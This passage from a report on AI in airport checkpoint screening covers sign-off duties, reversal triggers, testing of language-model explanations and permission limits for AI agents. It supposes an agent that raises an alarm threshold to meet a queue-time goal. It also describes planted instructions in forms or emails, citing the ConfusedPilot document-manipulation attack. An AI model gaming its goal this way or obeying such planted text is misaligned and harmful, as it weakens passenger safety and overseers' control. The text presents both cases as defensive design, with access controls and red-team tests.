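Even ten weeks may be too short if the system keeps reusing a small library of pictures. But the calculation leaves out any benefit from giving screeners more time for each alarm. The airport could measure that benefit in a second stage, with one group of screeners reviewing only alarms and another checking the remaining images as a backup.

The table suggests who should sign before the lane changes over.

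| Who signs | What the signature confirms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | The version, the threshold and every known weakness | The complete test history, including failed attempts |
| Independent laboratory | The software meets the minimum for each listed threat | Results on separately packed bags and on attempts to evade detection |
| Shift supervisor | Screeners have enough time to examine each alarm | Staff rosters and results on planted cases |
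| Airport security manager | The lane can return to full viewing within 15 minutes | A timed, unannounced drill |
| National authority | The loss of detection is acceptable | All of the above, and the ten-week trial |

The authority signs last, and only it can accept the loss, because the airport benefits from faster lanes while passengers bear the risk. Its permission covers one lane and one software version for six months. If nobody renews it, the lane returns to full viewing. Without this expiry, a temporary arrangement could easily become permanent because no official reviewed it.

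The shift supervisor can reverse the change at any time without asking anyone, but she needs the authority's agreement to restore it. A needless reversal slows queues for a few hours, while a delay in reversing could let a weapon through. Viewing every image takes about 15 hours of screener time a day at 200 images an hour. An airport that has dismissed the screeners who did this work no longer has a fallback, even if its written plan includes one.

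She should also have to reverse the change after certain events, such as screeners finding a weapon in the random sample of cleared images, even if she thinks the lane is working well. Suppose screeners still check one cleared image in twenty and catch 80 percent of the weapons in that sample. Even if European passengers carried as many guns as American ones, fewer than four a year would come through this lane. The software would miss one about every five years, and screeners would find a missed gun in the sample only about once in 135 years. Finding even one would therefore be strong evidence that the software has become much worse than it was in testing.

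The same trigger would not work for a whole country. With a thousand such lanes, the sample would reveal a missed gun about every seven weeks even if all the software worked as promised. A national office would need to look for several finds close together, or for finds of the same type of weapon.

Alarm-only viewing should also end if the number of alarms falls without explanation, for example from the usual 150 or so a day to fewer than 110. It should also end if the software running is not the approved version, or if there is a warning about a weapon that nobody has tested the software on. Full viewing then protects passengers while someone investigates.

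The airport can tell travellers, on a sign and on its website, that software decides which images an officer sees. Travellers do not need to know the threshold or the list of tested weapons. The airport should also explain how to report medical equipment that repeatedly sets off the alarm, and give these reports to whoever decides on the six-month renewal.

### Asking why the software flagged a bag

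Holden and colleagues describe emerging systems in which a screener can type "Show me why this bag was flagged". A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent writing, then answers in plain English. They think this could make complicated software easier to use and shorten screeners' training.

The detection software makes the detections. The language model receives the detector's output, such as the label "pistol" and a score, perhaps together with the image, and writes a sentence that fits. Unless engineers have connected the two much more closely, the language model has no access to the calculations that led to the alarm.

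Suppose most of the pistols in the detector's training images happened to be in one make of tray, so the detector learned to respond partly to the tray. A passenger puts a hair dryer in such a tray, the detector raises an alarm, and the language model generates the explanation that a dense, L-shaped object resembles a pistol. This describes the picture sensibly but does not give the reason for the alarm. The model would have generated the same explanation if the detector had responded only to the hair dryer, so the explanation cannot show whether the tray contributed to the alarm.

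An engineer can test a system's explanation of an alarm by changing the image. Suppose the system attributes the alarm to a hair dryer. If she digitally removes the hair dryer and the alarm remains, the explanation was wrong. If she keeps the hair dryer but replaces the tray, and the alarm disappears, the system was reacting to the tray. A vendor that claims its system explains alarms should repeat this test on several hundred images and report how often the stated cause was the real one.

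Visual aids need the same check. Holden and colleagues say that boxes and heatmaps drawn over the image can communicate a model's reasoning. A box helps an officer see where to search, but it doesn't show why the model flagged that spot. A heatmap estimates which parts of the image affected the result, and an engineer can test that estimate by removing those parts.

A wrong explanation is most dangerous when it is reassuring. If the language model describes a pistol as probably a hair dryer, a tired screener may clear it. In the experiments by Howard and colleagues, a simple label shifted people's judgement of two faces, and a well-written sentence might well influence them more. Screeners should therefore record their own judgement before reading the explanation, and the language model should have no way to clear an alarm.

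Other questions are safer because a screener can check the answers. Another example from Holden and colleagues is comparing a detection with the previous day's flagged items. The system can answer by retrieving records, which it should show beside its summary so that anyone can check the summary. For the original question, the interface could show the score, the threshold, the software version and the three most similar past alarms, with what officers found in each bag. The screener would learn more about the alarm from this than from an invented reason.

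Language models also need a different kind of testing because, unlike a fixed detector, some AI systems may give different outputs for identical inputs, as *A Practitioner's Guide* points out. A tester should therefore ask a language model the same question many times and count how often the answer changes in a way that would affect what an officer does.

Machine-written text can also end up in official records. One US airport in the case studies by Holden and colleagues used AI to transcribe its security radio traffic. Staff found the daily logs "surprisingly accurate" and estimated that they were 75 percent accurate before any human correction. That may be good enough for finding a conversation, but an investigator who used such a log to establish who ordered a lane to stay open could be badly misled. Staff also found that people had marked some of the documents as public when they should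 have been restricted. *A Practitioner's Guide* recommends labelling AI-produced data and checking its quality separately. An incident report should carry such a label until an officer has compared it with the recording.

### What an agent may touch

An agent is a program, often built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching databases, changing settings and sending messages. Holden and colleagues describe "fully AI employees" for security monitoring and dispatch as a near-term possibility, and leave the rules for governing them to future research. Airports should limit what agents can do without waiting for that research.

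An airport might tell an AI agent to keep the wait at one lane below ten minutes and give it access to the lane's settings. The agent could shorten the queue immediately by raising the alarm threshold, because fewer bags would need a search. It would then meet its goal, and the lane would look well run in its records. The agent's instructions could forbid this, but a language model's behavior also depends on the other text it is given, which can outweigh those instructions. The reliable safeguard is a separate access system that blocks the change.

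An attacker can also supply other text that a model reads. Holden and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration called ConfusedPilot, in which researchers manipulated the documents a language model consulted for its answers. At an airport, someone might put a false instruction in a lost-property form or an email that an AI agent later reads. An agent that reads messages from outsiders should therefore have no access to screening equipment, even if each kind of access seems harmless alone.

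| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read alarm counts and equipment status | Allowed, with a record of each request |
| Draft an incident report | Allowed, but an officer checks and signs it |
| Send staff to another lane | Only after a supervisor approves |
| Search a police database or watchlist | Only for a named officer, one search at a time |
| Change a threshold, clear an alarm or install software | Never |
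| Edit or delete a log | Never |

Each agent also needs its own account, so that investigators can separate its actions from those of staff. A limit on actions per hour would keep a mistake in one lane from spreading to the whole airport before anyone noticed. An employee of a small US airport gave Holden and colleagues a simpler rule: keep an AI assistant off any computer connected to the national crime database. This physical separation is crude, but it still works when the permissions are set wrongly.

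Testers should try to make the agent exceed its authority. They can give it a task that it can complete only by changing a forbidden setting, and check whether the access system blocks the attempt and alerts a person. Even if the system blocks the attempt, someone should investigate it as an incident. Testers should also press the off switch in the middle of a task and check that no half-finished change remains.

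These rules also have to cover other companies' AI agents, because airlines, shops and ground handlers connect their own systems to the airport's. *A Practitioner's Guide* recommends that airports decide which AI applications these companies may introduce on their own and which require approval. Any application that can send data to a screening or border system should require approval.

### Whether detailed rules slow better detection

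A developer with an improved detector can object that every week of testing keeps the old one in use for longer. American standards already take years to reach airports, and nine requirements could add to the wait. A rough calculation shows that this objection deserves an answer.

If US checkpoints catch 95 percent of guns, passengers bring about 7,000 a year. If a new version would cut the miss rate from 5 to 3 percent, delaying it for ten weeks of testing would let about 27 extra guns through. If a faulty version raised the miss rate to 15 percent and nobody noticed for ten weeks, about 135 extra guns would get through. Assuming that testing reliably finds such faults, ten weeks of it are worthwhile only if more than about one version in six is faulty.

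If the test takes one week instead, the delay lets about three more guns through, and the test is worthwhile if more than one version in fifty is faulty. The calculation leaves out deliberate attackers, so it understates the value of testing.

So the amount of testing should depend on what the airport wants to change. If screeners still view every image, they will catch some of the new version's mistakes, so a week of regression tests may be enough. The ten-week trial in the lane example was meant to decide whether to remove the screeners' check altogether. Repeating it for every update would do more harm than good.

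Rules may also not be the main cause of delay. In the case studies by Holden and colleagues, the airport with the radio transcripts stopped expanding the system because the vendor charged for each line and the old telephone equipment was hard to connect. Another airport limited its perimeter cameras partly because it had too few staff to train and maintain the software. These airports were buying equipment for their own use, without the government approval that checkpoint detectors need, so their experience is only weak evidence about screening. But it suggests that faster approval alone would not bring better detectors into use quickly.

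Detailed guidance also goes out of date. *A Practitioner's Guide* appeared in June 2026 with a timetable for the AI Act that the Digital Omnibus changed in July. Guidance for checkpoints could keep its requirements and tests in a public document and put the dates, threat lists and error limits in annexes, some of them secret. The authority could then add a new explosive to the list within days, without revisiting who must sign.
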